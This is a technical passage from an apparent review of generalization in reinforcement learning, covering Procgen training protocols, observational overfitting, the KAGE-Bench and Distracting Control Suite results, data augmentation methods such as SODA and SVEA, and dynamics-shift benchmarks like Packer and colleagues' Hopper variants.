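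Reward differences of about 1/H can be enough to make a good shared policy hard to find. Malik and colleagues construct environments whose deterministic transitions are identical and whose rewards differ by only this much. Each environment is easy to solve by itself, one policy is optimal from the start in all of them, and the agent can query any state without travelling there. Finding a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's can still take a number of queries that grows like the smaller of |A|^H and 2^d, where |A| is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With 4 actions and 20 steps, |A|^H is about a trillion.

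The problem is hard because each environment has several good solutions, but only one is common to all of them. Malik and colleagues give the example of a robot that can complete a task at any of several goals, only one of which stays in the same place from task to task. Solving one task reveals a goal, but probably not the shared one. Differences of 1/H per step add up to about 1 over an episode of H steps, which is enough to hide the shared solution among all the possible paths. The same result holds if the rewards are identical and the transitions differ slightly. It also applies to methods that first learn a common representation of the environments, because learning a representation that made the problem easy would itself take that many queries.

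Malik and colleagues remove this obstacle for environments that share the same deterministic transitions by requiring a stronger condition, that a single policy is nearly optimal from every state and not just from the start. A simple algorithm then works, and the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially. At each step it samples several environments, estimates how much reward each available action could lead to in each one, and chooses the action with the highest average. Without the stronger condition, that action can be a bad choice. It may lead to a region where every environment has a high-reward path, but the paths differ, so no single policy can collect all those rewards.

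This positive result holds however much the rewards differ, as long as the shared policy exists. Similar rewards are therefore not sufficient for easy learning and, in this setting, not necessary either. These are worst-case theorems, so they do not show that any particular benchmark is hard, and the positive one covers only deterministic environments with shared transitions.

Other assumptions can make up for a small number of environments. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, assume that the dynamics and rewards vary in a regular way with the context's parameters. They use this regularity to modify the Bellman equation, which relates a state's value to the values of the states that can follow it, so that an agent can train in one context and do better in others. For deterministic control tasks,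 they approximate the modified equation by adding artificial samples to the training data, and simulations supported the method. The assumption is plausible for friction or gravity, where a small change usually has a small effect. It doesn't help with reversed controls, because there are no intermediate settings to extrapolate from.

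## What benchmarks vary, and what procedurally generated levels can show

Changes in observations, dynamics and reward affect the best policy differently, so it matters which of these changes the available test environments include. Kirk and colleagues reviewed 55 environments that researchers could use for zero-shot tests, recording which parts of each differ between contexts.

| Part that varies | Environments that vary it | Environments that vary nothing else |
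|---|---|---|
| Starting states | 42 (76%) | 9 |
| Observations | 29 (53%) | 10 |
| Reward | 20 (36%) | 0 |
| Dynamics | 19 (35%) | 1 |

The middle column adds up to more than 55 because 34 environments vary several parts. RWRL, a suite of simulated control tasks, is the only environment listed as varying dynamics alone. But the survey's own table lists it as also varying reward and starting states, so the correct count for dynamics alone may be zero.

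The imbalance arises because some changes take more work than others. A programmer can recolor or rearrange objects without touching the rest of a simulator, but varying the dynamics requires a physics engine with adjustable parameters. If the reward changes, the agent also has to be told, or no single policy can be optimal in every environment. Of the 55 benchmarks, Kirk and colleagues found only one, the robotics suite CausalWorld, that made all four parts easy to vary.

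These counts are out of date, as the survey first appeared in 2021 and was published in a journal in 2023. A newer survey, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), examines more than 200 environments but sorts them by other properties, such as the number of agents, the type of action and how often rewards arrive. None of its seven dimensions covers which part of the environment changes between training and testing, so it cannot provide newer counts for the table. It also defines "task" differently, including the starting states along with the reward, so starting the corridor agent in a different cell would give it a new task.

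Two benchmarks from 2026, KAGE-Bench and a platform game called LSP-Env, vary only what the agent sees. C-Procgen, from 2023, lets researchers control game mechanics and rewards. Three examples are too few to show whether the overall balance has shifted, but purely visual tests are still popular.

### How a seed makes a level

In 21 of the 55 environments, the context is at least partly a random seed, which a program uses to make many choices at once. In CoinRun, a simple example, the agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, and touching an obstacle ends the episode. To build a level, the program randomly picks a difficulty from 1 to 3. It then uses that difficulty to randomly pick the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles. The same seed always produces the same level, and there are about four billion seeds.

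*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to Procgen's 16 games, one of which is a version of CoinRun. In every game, the agent sees a small color image and chooses from the same 15 actions. The seed determines the layout, the position and timing of objects, and the pictures used for backgrounds and characters. It also sets game-specific features, such as maze size in Maze or the number of lanes to cross in Leaper.

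Kirk and colleagues list Procgen as varying starting states and observations, but a few games don't fit that description well. In Chaser, a game similar to Pac-Man, the enemies make pseudorandom decisions that depend on the seed, so the same move in the same visible position can turn out differently in two levels. In Plunder, the seed determines which ships are enemies, so what earns a reward changes between levels, and a target in the corner of the screen shows the color to shoot. One could also treat these settings as part of the starting state, as Kirk and colleagues presumably do.

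Some features of the levels stay the same whatever the seed. In CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end, so testing on more ordinary levels can't show whether an agent has learned to find the coin or just to go right. Researchers later tested this by moving the coin.

### One level, a few levels, or nearly all of them

When the context is only a seed, an experimenter can choose how many levels to train on and little else. Kirk and colleagues describe three protocols.

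The most demanding is to train on a single level and test on all of them. They found no purely seed-driven environment that used it, probably because it is so hard. An agent trained on one level may meet unfamiliar objects in the next. Eight Procgen games have a single-level mode, but it tests exploration rather than generalization, since it involves no new levels. The designers picked levels where random play almost never finds a reward, and PPO still had an average return of 0 after 200 million steps.

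In Procgen's usual generalization test, an agent trains on a few levels and is then tested on the full distribution. Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels at the hard setting, or 200 at the easy setting for anyone with less computing power. An agent could do well in training by memorizing 200 levels, but a good test score shows that it learned something more general. (The full distribution includes the training levels, but 200 among billions make no practical difference.) Both sets of levels come from the same generator, so the best attainable returns are nearly equal and hardly any of the generalization gap is due to harder test levels.

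In the third protocol, the agent trains on all seeds except a few held out for testing. This is common in environments such as MiniGrid, which consists of simple grid worlds, and the NetHack Learning Environment, which is based on a dungeon game. Almost every training episode has a new level, so memorizing levels helps little, and the protocol mainly tests whether the algorithm can learn from a very varied set of levels. Kirk and colleagues consider it a weak test of generalization, but they recommend it as the default for all of reinforcement learning, in place of testing on the training environment.

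Recent papers follow the 200-level protocol with small variations. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests from seed 200 upward, while *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests on all easy levels. But Procgen scores don't always measure generalization. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains and evaluates on the same 200 fixed levels, so its scores measure only how well the algorithms learn.

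### How the gap shrinks

The original CoinRun experiments compared a small convolutional network with a deeper one called IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels each network solved after 256 million steps, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
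| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, the two networks perform equally badly on new levels. With 4,000 training levels, the gap is 11.8 points for the small network and 1.8 for IMPALA. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on the network as well as the game.

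The gap between the small network's training and test scores narrows partly because its training score falls. As the number of training levels grows from 100 to 4,000, its test score rises by 11.6 points and its training score drops by 9.3, so the drop accounts for nearly half of the narrowing.

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other games. In RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the part of the maze around it, a gap of 11.7 points between training and testing remained with 16,000 levels, and it fell below 1 point only with about 64,000. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with coins scattered around the level, the gap had almost closed at 6,400 levels, with an average return of 11.7 in training and 11.4 in testing. But with unlimited levels the agents earned about 15.9 in both, so more variety still improved their performance after the gap had almost closed.

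On Procgen, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) found that 1,000 levels were enough in MiniGrid but that Procgen needed more than 10,000, and attributed the difference to Procgen's greater variability. In many Procgen games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the *training* return, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set usually lowers performance on that set. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to act as a curriculum, in which the agent learns skills that it then uses on harder levels.

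### Where scores stand now

Procgen has no single current record, because recent papers use different games, data and training budgets. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained agents entirely inside a model of each game learned from recorded play. On seven games, these agents did better on new levels than agents trained with earlier methods. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) added noise to the network's internal features during training. Their method beat RAD, a standard image-augmentation method, on four of five games. We can't rank these two results because the agents in the first paper never played the real games during training.

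Keshari provides a recent baseline for ordinary PPO. After 8 million steps on 200 levels, agents were clearly better than random play on new levels in only five of eight games. This training run was short, and Keshari notes that the agents are weaker than those standard training produces. Three of the games got a longer run of 25 million steps. Their average score on new levels was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the maximum. This average includes the chance-level result on heist described earlier. Keshari's setup probably didn't cause that result, since the original Procgen results for heist ended at a similarly low score.

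A small gap in the short runs can also be misleading. In Procgen's version of CoinRun, the gap was only 0.02, but the agents scored just 5.72 out of 10 on new levels. In the shooting game StarPilot, the gap was indistinguishable from zero after 8 million steps and 2.11 after 25 million, although the longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game.

Small differences between methods can also be unreliable. By default, Procgen picks a different sample of test levels each time. When Keshari compared two networks on heist with three such samples, the p-value for the difference in test return ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference looked significant depended on the sample. In the same paper, Keshari audited 11 published codebases that test on new levels and found that six report a running average over episodes collected during training, which mixes results from several versions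 of the policy.

### What a seed mixes together

The main objection to seeded levels is that a new seed changes appearance and layout together. Suppose a seed sets both the wall color and the starting cell in the five-cell corridor, and two agents each earn 1 on the training seeds and 0.5 on new ones. One agent fails from half of the new starting cells, whatever the color, and the other fails with half of the new colors, whatever the starting cell. Their scores and generalization gaps are identical, and testing on more seeds would only measure the same 0.5 more precisely.

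Two further tests would tell them apart:

| Test | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| New starting cells, familiar colors | 0.5 | 1 |
| Familiar starting cells, new colors | 1 | 0.5 |

An experimenter who can choose only the seed has no direct way to set up either test. Kirk and colleagues point out that someone would have to label the generated levels or take the generator apart, and that even labels would only show a factor's value, not let anyone set it. They argue that this makes it hard to progress on specific problems, because researchers cannot study one weakness in isolation.

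*Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a method that encourages a network to represent each factor of variation separately. Measuring how well the network separates them requires holding factors fixed, which Procgen does not allow. *CARL* (2021), a benchmark with adjustable contexts, raises a related problem. If the context is visible only in the image, a low score can mean either that the agent failed to recognize the context or that it recognized it and still acted badly.

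*C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) shows that levels within Procgen's easy mode also differ greatly in difficulty, and that some are harder than levels from the hard mode. Researchers who want harder versions of Leaper cannot directly increase the number of lanes in Procgen.

Defenders of generated levels can reply that agents need the variety. Cobbe and colleagues demonstrated this by training Procgen agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where each success led to the next level and any failure ended the episode. The agents became competent at the first several levels and rarely got past the twentieth. When the levels came in random order at test time, the agents proved to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. An earlier benchmark based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games used the games' own levels, but there were so few that agents struggled to generalize and progress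 was hard to measure, and designing 10,000 levels by hand would be impractical.

Kirk and colleagues accept this argument. They agree that generation is often the only good way to produce a large diversity of states, and object only to environments where the seed controls everything. A mixed score is also the right measure when an agent will face new levels from the same generator, since the user then wants to know its average on such levels. But a generator can produce thousands of varied levels and still let the experimenter control its settings, for example by holding the background fixed.

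### Opening up the generator

Some environments already combine procedural generation with direct control by the researcher. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, a program generates the floor layouts while the researcher controls the visual features. In MiniHack, the researcher specifies as much of a level as they like in a description language, and the generator fills in the rest. Kirk and colleagues recommend this combination for future benchmarks.

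*Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ko and Ok, 2022) modifies Procgen itself to test agents separately on unseen backgrounds and unseen levels. The paper studies when to train an agent on altered images, such as images with changed colors. A single mixed test would not show whether a gain from this training came from better handling of new backgrounds, new layouts or both.

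Tan and colleagues built C-Procgen by rewriting the source code of all 16 games so that users can set the parameters directly. They count more than 200 parameters, including the agent's speed and jumping ability, the size of the reward, the dimensions of the map and how much of it is visible. In principle, an experimenter could change the dynamics while keeping the same kind of map, or change the map while keeping the same dynamics. Each step takes only about 10% more computing time than in the original Procgen.

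Tan and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this freedom. C-Procgen came with no standard test, so studies that choose different settings are hard to compare. The original Procgen leaves little to adjust, so studies that follow its 200-level protocol use roughly the same test.

*Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2024), by the same researchers, uses C-Procgen to examine how agents learn. They trained PPO on nine games without restricting the levels, so the study concerns learning, not the generalization gap. In Ninja, a platform game, they tracked the agent's score separately by the number of sections in a level and the width of the gaps between platforms. Agents mastered short levels with narrow gaps early and long levels with wide gaps last, even though every kind appeared equally often. The other games showed a similar progression. This supports the earlier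 suggestion that a large set of levels acts as a curriculum.

Tan and colleagues also removed the easy, medium or hard levels from training. This hurt performance in some games, while in others the agents learned enough from the remaining levels to cope with the missing ones. The case for variety is therefore stronger for some games than for others, and the number of training seeds alone can't show which kinds of level matter.

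Even this study did not separate every factor. It kept the original easy mode's settings for Ninja, in which wider gaps come with a higher chance of bombs, so a low score on levels with wide gaps could be due to the gaps or the bombs. C-Procgen would allow a test with wide gaps and no bombs.

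## Experiments that change only what the agent sees

Experimenters can separate the effects of appearance from those of layout by keeping the control problem fixed and changing only the images the agent receives. A theorem by Cherepanov and colleagues implies that, for a memoryless policy, any change in return must then come from how the policy responds to the new images.

### Irrelevant features that track progress

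In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) gave an early example from the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where agents earn reward by moving right. They mapped which pixels influenced an agent's choices. The timer and score in the corner of the screen stood out, along with clouds and other scenery, all of which change steadily as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target reward of 5,000 on the 47 training levels. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small convolutional network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA.

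Song and colleagues call this *observational overfitting*. The agent's choices come to depend on features of the observation that are irrelevant to the underlying problem. The Sonic levels also differ in layout, so to isolate the effect they took a fixed MDP and built artificial observations from its state s:

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The function f encodes the state the same way in every environment, while g_θ encodes it differently for each θ, and h joins the two parts. Both parts track the state, so the agent can succeed within a training environment by reading either one, but only f is still reliable in a new environment.

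A small example shows why training doesn't settle on f. Suppose the right action is the number s. Slot 0 of the observation always contains s, and each level also puts a copy of s in a slot of its own. The policy multiplies each slot by a learned weight and adds the results. With one training level, any weights on the two slots that sum to 1 give the right action. Gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights to reduce the error, raises both equally from zero, so each ends at 0.5. In a new level, the copy is in a slot with zero weight, so the action is half the right size. With nine training levels, every level raises the shared weight, but only one raises each copy's weight. The shared weight ends at 0.9 and each copy's weight at 0.1, so the training error is zero, as it was with one level, but the action in a new level is now 90% of the right size.

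Song and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-step linear control problem, where gradient descent cannot remove the dependence on g. In longer linear problems, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. Adding linear layers reduced the gap. These layers don't let a policy compute anything new, so they must affect which of the many perfect training solutions the algorithm finds.

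The researchers also showed agents only the g part, so the agents could do nothing but memorize. On a linear control problem, the small convolutional network could memorize 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA could memorize two but not five, and a larger IMPALA could not memorize even two. The networks rank in the opposite order for generalization in CoinRun, where the larger IMPALA does best. A network's size is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will memorize.

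### Control tasks with new colors, cameras and backgrounds

Song's artificial inputs look like nothing a camera would record. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) makes more realistic changes to the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as walking and balancing a pole. It recolors the objects, moves the camera or puts a video in the background, but leaves the physics unchanged.

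Agents trained on the plain tasks handled new colors best and new backgrounds worst. Each kind of change has a scale from 0 to 1. The best methods lost half their score at 0.6 for color and at 0.2 for the camera, where the camera swings by up to 18 degrees. For backgrounds, they lost half before the video made up a tenth of the blended image. The scales have no common unit, so this ordering depends partly on how the designers set their ranges.

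Training with the distractions helped agents handle changes to the camera and especially the background, but hardly helped with changes in color. Adding more training videos raised the score on unseen videos only up to a point. Stone and colleagues also found that combined distractions lowered scores more than multiplying their separate effects would predict. For example, if new colors alone left an agent with 80% of its score and a new camera position alone left it with 70%, multiplying would predict 56% for both together.

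*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which uses tasks from the same suite. Agents train in one fixed setting and are tested with random colors or natural video backgrounds. Researchers now commonly use the benchmark to compare methods, but it covers few visual factors.

### KAGE-Bench

KAGE-Bench covers more factors and separates them more strictly. Its agent runs to the right through a simple platform game and succeeds if it covers 490 units within 500 time steps. The agent is a convolutional network trained with PPO for 25 million steps. It sees one image at a time and has no memory. Cherepanov and colleagues defined 34 pairs of training and test settings. The two settings in a pair have the same dynamics and reward, and their images differ in only one visual factor, such as the background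 or the lighting. They trained ten agents with different random seeds for each pair, or 340 runs in total.

The table gives the average results for each axis. Losses are percentages of the value in the training setting.

| What changes | Pairs | Success, training | Success, test | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters over the whole image | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% |
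| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Color of the platforms | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Agent's own appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% |

Training success is below 1 partly because some runs never learned the game. Several settings average 0.90 with a standard error of 0.10, which is what nine perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

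### Why distance or return alone misleads

Average distance alone understates the harm that filters do. When a filter removed all color from the image, agents still covered 436 units on average, compared with 499 in training, but their success rate fell from 100% to 2%. Random color jitter slightly increased the average distance, while the success rate fell from 80% to 7%. However, the success rate can exaggerate the harm, because an agent that stops at 480 units counts as a failure just like one that never moves.

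The problem with return is that it depends heavily on how many unnecessary jumps the agent makes. With the game's default settings, the agent earns about 100 points for crossing the whole course, but loses 10 for each step with a jump and 5 for each step without horizontal movement. Under strong image noise, agents had an average return of −369 and finished 13% of episodes. In one of the ordinary training settings, their average return was lower, at −455, but they finished 70% of episodes.

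A policy that always runs right and jumps finishes 59% of episodes, with a return of about −5,000. A random policy never finishes but gets a better return, about −3,900. A higher return therefore doesn't mean that an agent finishes more often. Success rate alone is also a poor test of vision, because constantly running and jumping requires none.

A policy that ignores the screen finishes 59% of the time, which is more often than the trained agents finish in the test setting in five of the table's six rows. Only the agents with a changed appearance match it, at 0.60. The trained agents have learned to jump sparingly, which reduces penalties but makes success depend on seeing the obstacles. A score of 0.42 on new backgrounds is therefore weaker evidence of visual skill than it looks.

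### Testing the design

For each run, Cherepanov and colleagues took the best value of each measure at any checkpoint, separately for the training and test settings. The reported scores are averages of these values over the ten runs. They used the best values because test performance can rise and fall during training, and they wanted to find out whether a method could close a gap in principle. But a user without access to the test setting cannot tell which checkpoint does best there.

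If anything, this choice makes the losses look smaller. The checkpoint with the best training success has a training score equal to the reported maximum and a test score no higher than the reported test maximum, so its loss is at least as large as the one in the table. Taking a maximum also tends to favor lucky evaluations, although this effect should be modest with 128 episodes per evaluation.

The order of the rows is much less reliable than the size of the losses. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of agent, and they deliberately kept some easy ones. None of the ten background pairs is close to the background average of 53.3%. In the five pairs where agents trained on plain black, average success fell from 0.91 to 0.03, a loss of about 96%. In the other five, it fell from 0.89 to 0.83, a loss of about 7%. If only the first five pairs were counted,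 background would move from fourth place to first, ahead of filters.

Backgrounds would then be the most damaging change in both KAGE-Bench and the Distracting Control Suite. Their results for color still seem to conflict, since color was the mildest change in the Distracting Control Suite but produced some of the worst failures in KAGE-Bench. However, the Distracting Control Suite recolors the objects in the scene, while a KAGE-Bench filter alters every pixel. The agents and tasks also differ.

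Some test settings may also hide information that the agent needs. Adding seven moving shapes identical to the agent reduced success from 0.75 to 0.06. An agent that sees one image and has no memory may be unable to tell which shape it controls, whereas an agent with memory could press a button and see which shape responds. Strong noise and extreme brightness can also hide obstacles. In all nine filter pairs, the agent trains without the filter, so there is no reference policy to show what success was attainable with it. The drops in success show that the agent's behavior changed, but some may have been unavoidable.

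KAGE-Bench also has only one game, with stylized images and simple physics. Cherepanov and colleagues present it as a diagnostic tool and caution against treating its ranking of axes as universal.

### Training on several backgrounds

Three pairs from KAGE-Bench show how much variety in training can matter.

| Training background | Test background | Success, training | Success, test |
|---|---|---|---|
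| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Three photographs | A different photograph | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The first two rows use the same test colors, so they can be compared directly. Training on three colors instead of one cut the loss of success from 98.9% to 18.8%, although none of the three appeared in the test. With one color, nothing in the training data distinguishes "the background is black" from "the way is clear". A network trained on three colors performs badly during training if it relies on the exact color, so training favors a more general solution.

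Agents that trained in front of a single photograph succeeded 94% of the time with that photograph and 85% of the time with a different one. Agents that trained in front of a black background succeeded only 6% of the time when tested with all 128 of the benchmark's photographs. A single photograph contains many colors and textures, which may provide much of the variety that a plain background lacks.

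Some of the benchmark's other curves can overstate generalization to new colors. They show success as the test set grows from black to black and white, then to black, white and red, and so on. Because black remains in every test set, an agent that succeeds only on black would still score about a half on the second set and a third on the third.

### How augmentation and invariant representations work

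Adding real variety to training often takes a lot of work, and data augmentation is an easier substitute. It alters the training images but keeps the rest of each recorded step. Suppose the corridor agent sees grey walls, presses "right" and moves closer to the goal. The training program paints the walls in the image red but keeps the action, the reward and the next state. The network can now learn that "right" works between red walls, although the agent has never entered a red corridor. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAD, which adds this method to most reinforcement learning algorithms, and reported better scores on new levels of several Procgen games.

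Hansen and Wang distinguish weak alterations from strong ones. A weak one, such as cropping the image slightly, can speed up learning but does little for generalization. They use two strong ones, random convolution and random overlay. Random convolution passes the image through a randomly initialized filter, which changes colors and textures. Random overlay blends the image half and half with an unrelated photograph. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that the DMControl Generalization Benchmark requires strong alterations like these.

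Strong alterations make training slower and less stable. Many algorithms adjust their estimate of an action's value toward a target, which they compute from the next image. Altering that image heavily makes the target fluctuate. A method called SVEA alters only the images used for the current estimate and computes the target from unaltered ones.

Another approach trains the network to give altered and original images the same internal description. *DeGuV* (2025) defines such an invariant representation as a set of features that the network computes from both a state and its visually disturbed version, and that contains what the task requires. If the features are identical, the actions are too, and the visual change cannot affect the return. Hansen and Wang's method, SODA, works toward this in five steps:

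1. The program takes a recorded image and makes a strongly altered copy.
2. The network's encoder, the part that turns images into features, processes the altered copy.
3. A second encoder processes the original. Its weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights, so its output changes only gradually.
4. The program adjusts the first encoder and a small prediction network so that the features of the altered copy predict those of the original.
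5. Between these updates, the reinforcement learning algorithm trains the encoder and the policy on images without strong alterations.

An encoder that gave every image the same features would satisfy step 4 perfectly, but the agent could not tell states apart, so step 5 would push the encoder away from that solution. SODA avoids much of the instability because the policy never learns from strongly altered images. In unseen environments, it scored higher than earlier methods in nine of ten cases on the benchmark.

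### When augmentation removes what the agent needs

Both approaches require the designer to know which features are irrelevant. If the wall color marks the location of the goal, random recoloring teaches the corridor agent to ignore the only useful cue, and the agent then faces the same problem as in the corridor with a hidden goal.

In KAGE-Bench, Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents on randomly cropped and resized images, and the agents succeeded only about 1% of the time, even in the training setting. They attribute this to the loss of exact screen positions, which the agent needs to judge distances and time its jumps. Cropping also sometimes removed the agent from the image. Covering random patches with color leaves everything in place, and PPO agents trained on images altered this way learned the game in every run, which supports their explanation.

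SVEA and two other methods, CURL and DrQ, also failed to learn the game. Their failures are harder to interpret because these methods combine spatial alterations with a different type of learning algorithm.

The colored patches improved success on seven of the eight hardest pairs, but a large gap remained. Test success rose from 0.06 to 0.34 with seven look-alike shapes, from 0.04 to 0.23 with four extra lights, and only from 0.01 to 0.03 with all hues shifted by 180 degrees. On the remaining pair, where the platforms change from cyan to red, test success fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Perhaps the patches taught the agent to treat any unfamiliar color as clutter and to look for cyan ground. An alteration that helps with most visual changes can make an agent worse at handling another, and an average over all eight pairs would hide this.

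### What recent methods gain

The image alterations have changed little since 2020, and most recent work instead changes how the network learns from the altered images. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026), for example, still uses random overlay and random convolution, choosing between them with equal probability for each batch of images.

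Several methods are for agents that learn a model of the environment and use its predictions to choose actions. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) explain in *VIGOR* that visual changes can hurt these agents twice. An unfamiliar image gives the model a bad starting point, and each prediction then builds on the error in the one before. Their method strongly alters half of the images in each batch. The model predicts several steps ahead from these images, and training pulls every prediction toward the features of the lightly altered images that actually followed. Strongly altering the whole batch, as simpler methods do, reached only 48% of VIGOR's score on the control suite.

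Park and colleagues trained nine methods on clean images and tested them under seven kinds of visual change, following the RL-ViGen benchmark. VIGOR had the highest average return. It beat the runner-up, an augmentation method called SRM, by 3.4% on the control suite and by 43.6% on Robosuite, a set of robot-arm tasks. The Robosuite lead depends on a minority of very high scores. With the top and bottom quarters of the results left out, VIGOR scored 58.7 on Robosuite and SRM 50.5. That is a lead of 16%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

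The same comparison is a reason for caution about Dr. G, an older method described in *Dream to Generalize* (Ha, Kim and Kim, 2025), which first appeared at a 2023 conference. Dr. G trains its encoder to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and dissimilar features to different images, and it applies a similar rule to the features its model predicts. It also learns to infer which action led from one predicted state to the next.

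Ha and colleagues report that Dr. G brought an average improvement of 117% in 10 of 12 test settings, with three runs each. Much of that percentage comes from very low starting points. On one hopping task, for example, a rise in return from 58 to 181 counts as a 212% gain. Earlier methods did better in the other two settings, both with easy video backgrounds. When Park and colleagues retested Dr. G on their wider set of visual changes, it scored 624 on the control suite, compared with 726 for SVEA and 626 for DrQ-v2, an agent trained with small random shifts of the image.

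Zelezetsky and colleagues add noise to a network's features instead of altering images. They first examined how a visual change affects those features. In their own platform game, the network converts each image into 256 numbers. They re-expressed these numbers along 256 directions, ordered by how much the features vary along each one during training. New backgrounds moved the average features a long way, but 87.5% of this movement lay along the first ten directions. The network already used these directions in training, but the new images pushed the features to values the policy had rarely received.

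Their method therefore adds random noise along the leading directions during training, scaled to the features' normal spread in each direction. Noise of about 0.9 standard deviations worked best. The best return in their game rose by up to 20%, while equally strong noise in all directions made the agents worse. On Procgen, the method had the highest final score on Bigfish, but a rival method, CTRL, was clearly better on Heist. The best amount and timing of the noise differed between games, so a user would have to tune them without seeing the test images. The method's advantage also shrank when the researchers inverted all colors or changed the background, distractors and agent together, because these changes moved the features in directions that had mattered little in training.

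Results on real robots are similar. *Augmentron* (2026) replaced half of the real training data with visually altered data. Success with unfamiliar objects in view rose from 18.0% to 45.3% over 150 trials, but it also rose in familiar conditions, from 66.7% to 76.7%. The gap between the two narrowed from about 49 points to 31. The altered data made the robots better in general and less sensitive to unfamiliar objects, though these objects still reduced their success rate by about two fifths.

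### How to test for an observation shift

The most direct test is to save a set of states from a simulator, draw each one in the training style and in the test style, and compare the policy's action probabilities for the two images. Zelezetsky and colleagues similarly hold the state fixed when they compare features. Comparing action probabilities shows where the policy's choices change, before one bad move leads the agent into unfamiliar states and causes others. In the platform game, it could show whether a filter makes the agent jump too late or overlook the gap entirely.

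Complete episodes are still necessary, because a changed action may be harmless in one state and end the episode in another. Each test should change one visual factor and report both return and task success for the same checkpoint, chosen without using the test results. The scores of a policy that ignores the screen show how much success is possible without vision. Training a reference policy in the test style shows how much success is still possible with the changed images.

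Researchers should then test the same agent on combinations of these changes, because an agent that passes every single-factor test may still fail when the background, colors and camera all change at once.

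## Experiments that change only the dynamics

Experimenters can also change the physics and leave appearances the same. In many of these experiments the agent receives only numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than images, so an unfamiliar appearance can't explain a failure. A heavier torso or a slipperier floor changes what each action does. It also leads the agent into states it seldom visited in training, such as higher speeds, and the network may handle those badly even where the right action hasn't changed.

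### An early benchmark

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered the physics of six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a one-legged robot hop. Each task has two or three adjustable parameters and comes in three versions. The default version keeps the usual values. The random version draws each parameter from a range around its default at the start of every episode, and the extreme version draws it from just outside that range. These are the values for the hopping robot, called Hopper:

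| Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

Packer and colleagues counted the episodes in which an agent reached a goal, such as walking 20 meters. Returns would have been harder to compare, because the reward in the walking tasks includes a penalty for energy use, which changes with the weight of the torso.

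Three scores summarize the results. "Default" is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the default version, and "interpolation" is the same for the random version. "Extrapolation" is the cube root of the product of the success rates in three tests: training on default and testing on random, training on default and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme. For example, rates of 60%, 20% and 50% give a score of 39%.

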